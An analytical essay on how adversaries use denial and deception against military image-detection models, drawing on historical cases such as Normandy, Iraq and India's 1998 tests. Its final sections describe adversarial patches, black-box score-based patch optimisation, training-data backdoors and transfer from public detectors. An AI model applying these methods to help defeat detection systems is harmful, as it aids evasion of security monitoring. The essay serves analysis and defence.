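# Enemy Denial and Deception Against Detection Models That Intelligence Analysts Cannot Question

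## Detection models, analysts and opponents who know they are watched

Intelligence professionals use the term "denial and deception" for the ways people who know they are being watched hide what they have and fake what they lack. For most of the history of overhead reconnaissance, these people had to fool a human interpreter looking at photographs. Now they may first have to fool a detection model, a trained program that takes sensor data (satellite pictures, drone video, radar images, radio signals) and returns candidate objects or events, each with a score. The model searches the data first, and an analyst then examines the results, often without being able to find out why the model returned a particular candidate.

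### From image to alert

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a satellite image of several thousand square kilometres of coast contains missile launchers. Software cuts the image into small squares, and the model gives each square a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score tends to be higher the more the square resembles the pictures of launchers that engineers used to train the model. A score of 0.9 means a nine-in-ten chance of a launcher only if somebody has checked that nine in ten of the squares with that score really held one. An engineer or operator then sets a threshold. Squares that score above it become alerts, usually boxes on a map, and the rest stay in the archive, where nobody normally opens them.

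Marcum and colleagues searched about 90,000 square kilometres of China's south-eastern coast for surface-to-air missile sites. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020), a follow-up study, summarises their results. Their model worked on squares 227 pixels across, at one metre to the pixel, and cut the area that needed human attention to about 135 square kilometres. Reviewers checked some 2,100 candidate locations in about 42 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each, which was 81 times faster than a traditional search by eye. The area held 16 known sites, two of them discovered during the search, so nearly all the candidates were not missile sites. The reviewers never looked at the other 99.85 percent of the area, because the model was meant to spare them that work.

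Such a system can be very simple to use. In the one that *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes, the user draws a box on a map, waits (12 hours for the Crimean peninsula at high resolution) and receives small green boxes to zoom in on. Its developers say their models have a recall of over 90 percent. Recall, or hit rate, is the share of real targets that a model detects.

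A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of places without a target that the model flags as having one. In an invented example with 10,020 places, 20 hold a launcher and 10,000 do not. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 18 of the launchers and 100 of the empty places. The hit rate is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent, and the two launchers it does not flag are misses. The false-alarm rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1 percent. Even with rates that look this good, 100 of the analyst's 118 alerts are wrong, because empty places far outnumber launchers.

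The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more launchers. Suppose that at 0.8 the false alarms fall to 10 and the hits to 14. The analyst now has only 24 alerts to check, and more than half of them are right. But six launchers are missing from the screen, and the analyst can't tell that from the screen. At any threshold, a person at least glances at a false alarm and may catch it, while nobody notices a miss unless someone searches the same ground by other means.

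### Which error the opponent wants

Denial means keeping an opponent from seeing something, by hiding it, moving it or acting when no one is looking. Deception means leading an opponent to believe something false, by showing false evidence or by arranging true evidence misleadingly. Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, distinguish the two in much the same way, and add that they are intertwined in practice, because a cover story works only as long as the deceiver also conceals the facts that contradict it.

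The simplest form of denial works even when the model makes no error. If the launcher is in a tunnel when the satellite passes, the model correctly detects nothing on the empty road. The mistake comes later, when someone concludes that there is no launcher in the district, and no improvement to the model would prevent it.

Camouflage disguises a launcher that has to stay in view. Paint, netting, cut branches or a false roof can make it look like its surroundings or something harmless in the sensor's image. The aim is to make the model miss the launcher by scoring it below the detection threshold. An adversarial pattern, which is computed to make a model misread an object, can serve the same purpose. It need not mislead a person, who may see a launcher with an odd paint job.

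A decoy is an object or signal made to be mistaken for a real target. It is meant first to cause a false alarm, but it can also cause misses indirectly. If the enemy added fifty convincing dummy launchers to the invented case above, the analyst would either spend the day on dummies or raise the threshold until the list was manageable again, and the higher threshold would exclude more of the real launchers.

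Spoofing means sending or inserting a false signal that a sensor or database accepts as real. Jamming, which drowns out a signal, is denial. A ship that broadcasts a false position can cause both a false alarm at the position it reports and a miss at its real one. Markham (2026), deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* that several nations were developing their own means to jam or spoof satellite communications and GPS. The NGA analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services.

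An opponent with access to the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give wrong results only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular marking on a roof. Without the trigger, the model performs normally, both in tests and in use.

All of this takes some knowledge of the watcher. Godson and Wirtz thought in 2000 that America's adversaries had already learned a good deal about its intelligence methods and biases from leaks, published material, espionage cases and diplomatic protests. They also thought that a deceiver benefits from feedback on how the other side has interpreted the evidence it was shown.

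### What it means that an analyst cannot question a model

A detection model returns a box around an object and a confidence score, without the reasons for the detection. An analyst who doubts a colleague's reading of an image can ask for those reasons. The colleague might point to the length of the vehicle, the cables running from it or the fresh tracks, and the analyst can then consider whether a dummy would have those features too. Even a poor or wrong answer gives the analyst something to test.

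A model is opaque if its user cannot find out which features of the input produced its output. The reason is partly mathematical. Training sets more than 40 million numbers in ResNet-101, the type of network that Marcum and colleagues used, and even the engineers cannot tell from those numbers why one square scored 0.83 and its neighbour 0.12.

Secrecy can make matters worse. A company may treat the model's design and training images as trade secrets, or a government may classify them, so the analyst does not know, for example, whether the training images included a snow-covered launcher. Outsiders learn little. When reporters asked Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's main targeting software, how the military was using it, the company referred them to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’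 timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). These refusals to the press do not show how much analysts inside the system can find out.

The volume of detections also limits how much analysts can question. In MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, describes using AI to sift millions of detections a day. At the 1.2 seconds per candidate of the Chinese coast search, forty-two people could get through one million detections in an eight-hour shift, but they could do little more than confirm or reject each shape. Spending five minutes on each, enough to pull up older imagery and consider what else the object might be, would take more than 10,000 people the same shift. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) puts the agency's entire workforce, including contractors,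 at about 14,500. At this scale, even a perfectly readable model would go largely unquestioned. A better contract could address the secrecy, and more staff or fewer alerts could address the volume, but none of these would make the 40 million numbers readable.

Developers try to make up for some of this by attaching an explanation of why the model made the detection. The most common kind is the saliency map, an overlay that marks the regions of the image that most affected the model's output. Another is a set of similar examples, past images closest to the new one by the model's internal measurements, which the analyst can compare with it. The third is a written rationale, a sentence or two of reasons ("long eight-wheeled vehicle beside an earth bank"), which may or may not describe the computation that produced the score.

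### Present use

The best-documented programme is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017, at first to find and track objects in drone video that was arriving faster than people could watch it. According to its inspector general, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took operational control of Maven's imagery side in December 2022, and in November 2023 this became a programme of record, with its own funding in the defence budget. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took over the rest.

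The similarly named Maven Smart System grew out of the same project but does more. It is a Palantir product that combines detections with many other feeds on a shared map and carries them into planning. In a public demonstration reported by DefenseScoop, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, turned an object into a detection with three mouse clicks, moved the detection into a workflow, and then went on to proposed courses of action and a choice of weapon. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, and that Stanley credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or more than 340 a day. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine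 Corps has been widening access across the whole service since October.

A detection can have grave consequences even when no deception is involved. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm, and said afterwards that they had been farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but its output covered nothing more, and people judged that the vehicle should be attacked.

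Public documents give figures for the speed and number of detections, but not for their accuracy. Markham testified in March 2026 that NGA Maven had over 30,000 active users and had produced millions of detections, that combatant commands reported cuts of up to 80 percent in the time needed to find an object "in some cases", and that automated tools did about 30 percent of basic analytic work. The NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's benefits the improvement of its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no test results. It also mentions a pilot scheme to accredit models for robustness and reliability. In February 2026, inspectors general reported on the agency's adoption of Maven in the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*. According to the unclassified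 summary, the NGA has made significant progress but has no formal process to prioritise and standardise Maven's AI capabilities. The Department of War OIG's listing shows that the rest of the report is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check how often these models are right about targets in plain view, let alone about targets whose owners are trying to fool them.

Despite the large user numbers, US imagery analysis still relies mainly on people scanning pictures by hand, according to *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson 2026), which was published in August but is current only to 7 January. Shelby Pierson, formerly the NGA's director for analysis, writes that analysts treat automation as advisory, partly because they answer personally for their judgements and have little doctrine on what to do with a confidence score. She regards this as a strategic weakness. She proposes making machine-first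 detection the default and manual scanning an exception that must be justified, with continuous retraining as adversaries adapt.

Her account and Markham's can both be true, since a system can produce millions of detections while most analysts go on scanning as before. But the agency is moving in the direction she wants. NGA director Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp testified in April that the agency's data intake would more than triple by fiscal year 2032, and called AI tools for processing it a national security imperative (*Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, 2026). In May she promised a blueprint for turning the NGA into an "AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). Some of the agency's output already bypasses analysts. Freedberg (2025) reported that it labels certain products "machine-generated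 GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) to tell commanders and the president that no human has worked on them.

Netting or paint that hides a launcher from a detection model may not hide it from an analyst scanning by hand, because people and models have different weaknesses. As manual scanning becomes rarer, analysts check less ground this way, and more depends on how the model and its users cope with an opponent who is working against them. Does the model's accuracy on past imagery hold once opponents have reason to adapt? When an opponent does fool the model, does a low score or an alarm signal a problem, or is it a silent failure, an error that looks like any other output? Does an explanation attached to an alert help the analyst notice the error?

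## How deception has beaten analysts who could question their evidence

Before there were detection models, an analyst who doubted a report could order another photograph, have an agent questioned further, or make a colleague defend a reading of an intercepted message. Opponents still deceived these analysts often, sometimes on a very large scale. Those who later studied these deceptions mostly attributed their success less to clever disguises than to what the analysts already believed.

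### Starting from what the target believes

In the late 1970s the CIA's research office, which had little expertise in deception, hired consultants to study it. One result was the paper *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, which condensed the subject into ten maxims. The US Army's *FM 90-2*, a 1988 manual on battlefield deception, restates the maxims with much of the evidence and says that some rest on anecdote and common sense.

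Magruder's principle is that it is generally easier to strengthen a belief the opponent already holds than to change it. In the manual's historical data, deceivers built on the victim's expectations in 110 of 131 cases (84 percent), and they were more likely to achieve surprise when they did. A commander who expects an attack in the north will accept thin evidence for it and find innocent explanations for troops in the south. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, advised deceivers who must change a belief to open with evidence too strong to ignore and follow it quickly with more, because people tend to overlook or forget weak early hints that contradict their beliefs.

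Jones's dilemma, named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones, holds that deception gets harder as the target's channels of information multiply, because any channel the deceiver does not control may carry the truth. It also holds that the more channels the deceiver controls, within limits, the more believable the false story becomes, because the reports agree. Netting might hide an army from a camera, but if the other side also listens to radio traffic and runs agents, the deceiver has to provide false traffic and false agent reports that match the picture.

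Heuer thought uncontrolled channels were less dangerous to the deceiver than this suggests. He argued that when a deception confirms what people expect, they explain away the occasional report that contradicts it, and even a leak of the real plan may do the deception little harm.

### Ambiguity and false certainty

The manual describes two ways of misleading an opponent. Ambiguity gives the opponent more possibilities to consider, which makes the true one harder to pick out. Misdirection makes the opponent sure of one particular falsehood.

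Ambiguity about the target helps an attacker, but each additional plausible target adds less than the one before. Suppose an attacker can strike any of *n* places and the defender has troops for only one. If all the places look equally likely, the defender has a 1/*n* chance of guarding the right one, so the attacker finds it undefended with probability 1 − 1/*n*. That probability is a half with two places, two-thirds with three, and eight-ninths with nine, and it approaches 1 but never reaches it. Going from *n* places to *n* + 1 adds 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which is about 17 percentage points for the third place and about one point for the tenth.

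Whaley (1969) estimated in *Stratagem* that going from three plausible options to nine would at least triple the planning, the false messages and the dummy equipment, but by the formula it would add only 22 percentage points. The threats also have to be believable together. According to an account quoted in the manual, the Allies dropped several simulated threats while planning the 1943 invasion of Sicily because so many would have been hard for the Germans to believe, and because Sicily would have stood out as almost the only place that did not seem threatened.

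Misdirection needs only two possible targets, the real one and a decoy. If the defender believes the decoy and guards it, the attacker succeeds. Whaley considered this the ideal: "to make the enemy quite certain, very decisive, and wrong." But a defender who does not notice the decoy, or does not believe it, will probably guard the real target, so Whaley recommended keeping a third possible target. Suppose, for illustration, that the decoy fools the defender seven times in ten. With two targets, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.7. With three, a defender who is not fooled still has to guess between the other two, and the probability rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85.

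An analyst who sees several plausible possibilities knows that something is missing and has a reason to keep asking questions, but misdirection takes that reason away.

### Whaley's count

Whaley also produced the figures that most later writers on the subject rely on. He collected 168 military operations from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. Of these, 68 involved surprise or deception at the strategic level, meaning it affected the victim's mobilisation, deployments or overall strategy. Another 47 were smaller, tactical examples, and 53 involved neither surprise nor deception.

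Most of Whaley's tables cover 167 cases, because one more came too late to include. The attacker used deception in 84 of them, and it worked in 76. The 76 include two phases of the German threat to invade Britain, where no attack followed. Without deception, attackers achieved surprise in 30 of the other 83. Strict secrecy seems to have mattered far less than deception. The editor's introduction to Davis and Grabo's *Deception*, a paper in the CIA's in-house journal, summarises a 1972 talk in which Whaley credited passive security with only 4 of 61 strategic surprises and called deception the main cause or a significant factor in 82 percent of them.

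Attackers did much better when they achieved surprise. In the same talk, Whaley compared 50 battles that began with intense surprise and 50 that began with none. Attackers lost one of the battles with surprise and 30 of those without it. His book puts the average casualty ratio at 14.5 to 1 in the attacker's favour with surprise and 1.7 to 1 without it. A few mass surrenders account for much of that gap, and when Whaley removed the most extreme tenth of the cases, the ratios fell to 5.3 to 1 and 1.1 to 1.

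These numbers are less reliable than they look. Whaley worked from published histories that mentioned surprise or deception, or explicitly ruled them out, and he picked the tactical examples for illustration. He conceded that operations with neither feature were grossly under-represented. Adding them would only make surprise without deception look rarer, so their absence doesn't exaggerate the effect of deception. The way he found deceptions probably does. He recalled in the 2007 reprint that only six cases had come to him already labelled as deception, and that about halfway through the research he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. A ruse that nobody fell for produces no surprise, so this rule would not have led him to it. Failed deceptions are therefore likely to be missing, and the true success rate is likely to be lower than 76 in 84. Commanders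 who plan elaborate ruses may also be better at the rest of their job, which would account for some of the victories. The count also stops in 1968, so it omits later cases such as India hiding its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests and Serbian forces setting out decoys in Kosovo.

Whaley found that the victims had some more or less specific warning in every case, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because historians who know how a battle began can always find a warning for it. His ten cases of leaked war plans are stronger evidence. Heuer reports that the defenders obtained detailed plans before each of the ten attacks. They believed all five sets that were fake and rejected four of the five real ones as fakes. Ten cases are very few, but the defenders judged only one set correctly even though they had the documents and every reason to examine them.

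### Why contrary evidence does so little

Heuer's explanation comes from experimental psychology. The more ambiguous a piece of evidence is, the more people's expectations shape what they see in it, and intelligence evidence is nearly always ambiguous. Analysts also start early, when the evidence is least clear. Heuer cites a 1964 experiment by Bruner and Potter in which people who had first seen a blurred image had trouble recognising it even after it became clearer.

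Later evidence then arrives in pieces, each too small to overturn the first impression. American analysts said afterwards that, before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, they had hastily compared each day's report with the previous day's and never examined the accumulated evidence as a whole. More reporting might not have helped, because in the research Heuer reviews, extra information generally made people more confident in their judgements but no more accurate.

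A patient deceiver can use this to make something alarming look routine. According to the manual, German forces jammed British coastal radars at the same time every day in early 1942, until the operators attributed the interference to atmospheric conditions. On 12 February three large German warships left Brest and escaped up the Channel under cover of the jamming.

The Soviet Union used true announcements in much the same way. Davis, who ran the US government's warning centre, and Grabo, of his staff, write that Moscow had for years announced its major military exercises in Europe, and that some exercise had always taken place as announced. In the summer of 1968 it announced more exercises to cover the troop movements that preceded the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts reported these at face value. The past announcements gave them good reason to, but the Soviet Union had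 built that record and could choose when to depart from it. Some reviews written after the invasion still described the exercises as if they had happened.

Heuer doubted that being more suspicious would help analysts much, and thought it could make them easier to deceive. An analyst who begins to suspect deception trusts all the evidence less, and so relies more on prior beliefs. The analyst then has to decide which reports are false, and will almost certainly choose those that contradict these beliefs. If the deceiver has been reinforcing what the analyst already believed, the analyst will reject the true reports.

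Analysts who suspect deception can also see it where there is none. Almost any evidence can fit the theory that the enemy staged it, so the theory is nearly impossible to disprove. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem, which was sincere, was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack.

Deceivers can even exploit an analyst's diligence. According to the manual, successful deceptions commonly made the target work to obtain or interpret the evidence. In North Africa, the British printed a false map that showed rough ground as easy, and left it in an armoured car for the Germans to capture. The Germans, according to the manual, took the route recommended on the map.

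Most of Heuer's evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and he acknowledged that it was hard to apply to real intelligence work. He discussed the findings with experienced analysts, who recognised the errors, and he informally repeated several of the experiments with them. He accepted that a first serious look at the possibility of deception can reveal things an analyst has missed, but he objected to general suspicion and preferred to test rival explanations systematically.

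### The Pas de Calais, 1944

The Allied invasion of France is the usual example of Magruder's principle. Hitler and almost all his senior military advisers thought the Allies would most likely land at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The Allies knew this from reading German coded messages, a source they called ULTRA. They planned to land in Normandy, so they only had to maintain the Germans' existing belief.

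Whaley describes the Allied deception over the Normandy landings as one deception wrapped inside another. BODYGUARD concealed the overall Allied strategy, FORTITUDE I concealed the cross-Channel plan, and FORTITUDE II protected the operation in Normandy, so the Allies could lose surprise at one level and still keep it at the next. Much of the effort went into inventing an army group in south-east England, opposite Calais, with radio traffic and dummy landing craft. British intelligence controlled the German agents in Britain who reported on it.

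German intelligence questioned its agents by sending them lists of questions, but some of the agents were working for the British, who composed the replies. The British learned from the questions what the Germans wanted to know, and used the replies to support the false story. Heuer retells an episode from J. C. Masterman, who helped to run the double agents. The British tried to expose one of them to make the others look more trustworthy. They had the agent behave more and more blatantly, but the Germans still refused to believe that the agent had changed sides.

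After the landings of 6 June, German intelligence suspected that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come at Calais, and the German army kept strong forces there for weeks. This is an example of Heuer's paradox, because the Germans suspected a trick and so discounted an actual invasion.

It is uncertain how much the deception contributed, because the Germans had favoured Calais before it began. The Allies also staged a threat to Norway, and concluded that the ruse had worked when ULTRA showed that the German garrison was not leaving. But according to the manual, Hitler was keeping troops there for reasons of his own. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison called Normandy a merely tactical surprise, since the Germans knew an invasion was coming. Whaley disagreed, because not knowing where or how strongly the Allies would land was enough to keep the defenders in the wrong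 place.

### Iraq, 2002–2003

In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion of March 2003 and found no significant stockpiles of these weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

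The analysts had good reason to expect concealment. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from United Nations inspectors in the 1990s, and did not admit to an offensive biological programme until 1995. The estimate warned that the agencies were probably seeing only part of Iraq's activity because of its active denial and deception.

This expectation kept analysts from changing their conclusion when the evidence did not support it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 2004 that analysts had collectively presumed that the programmes existed, had read ambiguous evidence as proof of them, and had played down contrary evidence. The presidential commission on weapons intelligence, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that analysts had taken the lack of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding the programmes.

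Simple arithmetic shows where that reasoning goes wrong. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80 percent likely that the weapons exist, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that Iraq hides them so well that a search would miss them nine times in ten. If there are no weapons, a search always finds nothing. One empty search therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9, which lowers the probability to 78 percent. Ten independent empty searches would lower it to 58 percent. The analyst is right to change the estimate only slightly after one search. Better hiding would make the change even smaller, but an empty search can never raise the probability, because it is never more likely when the weapons exist than when they do not.

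The Silberman-Robb commission also examined a judgement based on overhead imagery. Analysts had seen a particular type of tanker truck at Iraqi munitions sites and associated it with chemical weapons. The commission found that they had relied far too heavily on this one ambiguous sign. They had also reported increasing activity at the suspect sites without realising that satellites had begun to photograph those sites more often, which may have accounted for part of the increase. The analysts could tell anyone who asked exactly which feature of the images had led to their conclusion, but being able to identify it did not make it a reliable sign of chemical weapons.

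Iraq is an odd case of deception because the weapons it was supposedly hiding did not exist. The Survey Group reported that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to remain unsure about them, so some of the ambiguity was deliberate, though not aimed at the analysts. Otherwise, the analysts largely misled themselves, whereas the German officers of 1944 had an opponent who reinforced their beliefs every day. Both groups discounted the evidence that should have corrected them by attributing it to enemy deception.

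### From human analysts to machines

All of these people had access to reasons and were still misled. In 1944 the deceiver supplied the reasons, and in 2002 the analysts' own expectations made weak reasons look strong. An explanation attached to a machine's alert could fail in both ways. An opponent might make it look right, or an analyst who already expected a launcher might accept whatever explanation came with the alert.

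Magruder's principle, however, applies more directly to the person who reads an alert than to the model that produces it. When a model scores one square of an image at a time, the score does not depend on where the enemy is expected to land, so the same tank would get the same score in Normandy as at Calais. The model's training data is the closest thing it has to a preconception. Jones's dilemma applies to models more easily, because a model that takes only one kind of image leaves the deceiver a single channel to control.

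These histories also do not test whether explanations help, because they include no comparison group of analysts who faced the same deceptions but could not ask for reasons. Such analysts might have done worse. Whaley's cases cannot show how often questioning worked, because a ruse that a good question exposed early would have left little for him to find. The reasons analysts sought also differed from the explanations a detection model can provide. A German officer wanted to know how an agent had obtained a report and whether the agent was loyal. A saliency map highlights features but does not show whether someone put them there to be seen.

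## How a target learns what gives it away

In 1944 the British could infer from the questions German intelligence sent its agents what it was looking for. In December 1995 the US ambassador to India gave the Indian government a more direct clue by bringing a satellite photograph to the prime minister's office in Delhi.

### The protest of 1995

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. In November 1995 it began preparing the site for another test, and US satellites photographed the work. Burr (2013) published declassified emails in which American officials puzzled over the pictures, and one email called the evidence "clear as mud". The officials were watching the cables that would carry measurements from the test shaft, a mound of earth for filling it, and trucks and people at a drilling site. The cables seemed to change shape from day to day, perhaps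 only because the satellite had photographed them from a different angle.

Washington protested anyway. In a telegram dated 10 December, the State Department (1995) told the embassy to arrange an urgent meeting. The ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a photograph of the site to A. N. Varma, principal secretary to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao, and warned that a test would backfire. Strobe Talbott, a former deputy secretary of state, later said Wisner had permission to show one photograph, according to Rediff's *US had asked India not to carry out N-test in 1995* (2006). President Clinton telephoned Rao, and no test followed, though Rao may never have meant to hold one. A State Department analyst wrote in January 1996 that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare a test without letting them conduct it.

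Accounts differ on how much the photograph gave away. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) says that the photograph showed the movement of vehicles and test equipment, and gave India an excellent understanding of the signs American analysts relied on. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, says only that the protest may have given India some insight into US collection. India had other sources too. The *New York Times* broke the story on 15 December 1995, and *Investigating the allegations of Indian nuclear test preparations in the Rajasthan desert* (Gupta and Pabian, 1997), a long study, drew on commercial satellite images, news reports and scientific articles. Even without any picture, India could infer from the protest that its precautions had not been good enough.

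### What India changed

A new government under Atal Bihari Vajpayee took office in March 1998, having campaigned on a manifesto that mentioned "inducting" nuclear weapons. This time the army engineers at Pokhran did much of their work at night. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, they returned heavy equipment to the same parking spot every dawn so that analysts would conclude it had never moved. They buried the cables and replanted the native plants over them, and shaped piles of sand to look like the local dunes. Clark adds that netting hid the shafts, the engineers used code words on the radio, and visiting scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore army fatigues on the site.

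India used these measures to disguise all the signs that American officials had watched in 1995: vehicles, cables, a mound of earth and people. But a careful engineer who had never seen Wisner's photograph might have thought of the same precautions. One of them may also have been a mistake. The Nuclear Weapon Archive points out that netting over a shaft that had been uncovered since the early 1980s could itself have attracted attention.

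India needed no American disclosure to know when to hide from the satellites. An Indian expert quoted by The Week (2018) explained that anyone can compute when a satellite will pass over a region. US officials came to believe that India had stopped suspicious work during the passes, according to AP's *CIA searching for answers behind its India-Nuclear failure* (1998). CIA director George Tenet told lawmakers that India had also picked a season of frequent sandstorms, which blocked the view and covered tyre tracks.

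India combined this denial with deception. The State Department counted 20 recent high-level contacts in which Indian officials had said there were no immediate plans to test. Some of those officials may have believed it, since even senior cabinet ministers did not know of the plans. Clark also describes a diversion at Chandipur, a missile range on the east coast, where India disguised preparations for a small Trishul missile as preparations for the much larger Agni. US satellites reportedly concentrated on Chandipur as a result. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the inquiry into the failure, told reporters he would not give that story much credence.

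### The pictures nobody had examined

India exploded three devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on the 13th. Jeremiah described the main conclusions of his report at a press conference in June 1998, though the report itself was still classified when Richelson (2006) collected the documents on the case in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*. He blamed a mindset among both analysts and policymakers, who assumed that Vajpayee's party would treat its manifesto as loosely as Western politicians treat theirs. He also found that the agencies coordinated their collection poorly, gave India too little priority compared with the "rogue states", and took far more pictures than their staff could read.

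A satellite recorded renewed activity and bulldozers at the Pokhran site on 8 May, according to Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), which summarises American press reports. Nobody raised the alarm until shortly after 3 a.m. on 11 May, when an analyst saw a photograph of fences coming down. Experienced officers took nearly five hours to arrive, and the devices exploded at about 6.14 a.m. Washington time. The Independent reports that clear evidence arrived earlier, at midnight. On either account, the agencies had evidence hours before the explosion.

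India had made the site look dull, so fewer people looked at it and the signs India failed to hide went unexamined. AP reported that the analysts responsible for India were not on alert that night because recent pictures had shown nothing unusual. Jeremiah said that only one analyst regularly covered the site. Afterwards, ten analysts spent about five days reviewing everything and could piece together signs of a coming test. They had the advantage of hindsight, which mattered because similar activity had gone on there for years. When asked how much of this was an American failure and how much an Indian success, Jeremiah answered "about equal".

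A detection model could have searched the picture of 8 May within minutes of its arrival, which is a good reason to use one. It would probably have found the bulldozers, but it might not have raised an alarm. Bulldozers are weak evidence at a site with years of digging, and a model trained on pictures from 1995 would have learned the signs that India had since removed.

### Feedback on a detection model

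India learned from the protest that its one attempt had failed. Someone hiding from a detection model wants the same kind of feedback, preferably more of it, to learn which changes lower the model's score.

Governments still give targets some of this information when they publish imagery to accuse a rival or show off a system. Boxes drawn on a published image show what the model found. If the image covers a whole vehicle park, the vehicles without boxes may show what the model missed.

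A target can also learn from strikes. Suppose an army parks twenty trucks under plain netting and twenty under netting with a heat-blocking lining, and the enemy hits twelve of the first group and three of the second. The lining probably helps, but a truck that survives may still have been on the enemy's target list. The enemy may have been short of missiles, or may have spared the truck to protect an intelligence source. An informer, rather than a model, may have given away the trucks that were hit. The army learns how well the lining works against the whole chain of sensor, model, analyst and commander, which may be all it needs to know.

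Captured equipment can reveal much more about the model. A drone that runs its detection model on board carries a copy of the model's parameters, and a captor who gets past the encryption can calculate exactly how each change to an image affects the score. Researchers call this a white-box attack. A model that runs in a data centre is much harder to capture.

Someone who can submit images and read the resulting scores doesn't need the model's internal numbers. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) belongs to a line of work that builds adversarial patterns from scores alone. Early methods estimated how the score *f* responds to each value *x* in the pattern by nudging that value up and down by a small amount *h*:

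slope ≈ (*f*(*x* + *h*) − *f*(*x* − *h*)) / 2*h*

The attacker then moves each value in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats. In the simplest version, each round of estimates takes two queries per value. A colour pattern 256 pixels square contains 196,608 values, so each round takes 393,216 queries, and the attacker needs many rounds. Newer methods work within a fixed limit on queries. A foreign army is unlikely to have an account on a classified system, but it might buy access to a commercial product that uses a similar model.

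The target's easiest option is to download a public model and practise on it. This works only if a pattern that fools the public model also fools the secret one.

### Transfer from one model to another

Researchers call this transfer. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) tested it with 28 public detectors, nearly all of them versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors. They made ten patches against each detector and tried all 280 on every detector.

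Each patch began as random noise. The software pasted it onto people in photographs, found the highest detection score the model gave, and adjusted the patch to lower that score. It went through the photographs 100 times, resizing, tilting and recolouring the patch at random so that the effect would not depend on one view. The software used scores only from the model under attack, but the patch can also fool other models because models that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. Bayer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Staff and others, in which attacks transferred better between two models the more their training data overlapped.

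The patches often reduced the accuracy of detectors with different designs. Patches made against larger models generally transferred better than those made against smaller ones, and patches made against a few detectors hardly transferred at all. Most detectors also did worse when the researchers covered part of each person with a plain mid-grey square. Bayer and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training, because software commonly fills the gaps around training images with that grey. If so, an opponent could guess a weakness from common engineering practices without seeing the model.

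All 28 detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of photographs, which probably makes transfer look easier than it would be against a secret model. A model trained on classified satellite images has less in common with anything an opponent can download, unless its engineers started from a public model, as they commonly do. Even shared training data does not guarantee transfer. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), patches made for YOLOv2 worked 10.5 to 13.8 percent of the time on its successor, YOLOv3, and failed on two detectors of a different design, though all four had been trained on COCO.

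More recent patterns transfer better between models. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes patches that worked best against YOLOv2, the model they were made for, but also transferred well to YOLOv5 and moderately well to DETR, which has a different design. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports transfer in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which are also built differently. Attackers can also design a pattern against several models at once to exploit what they share. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used two detectors to design its patches, which also degraded the performance of detectors not used in the design.

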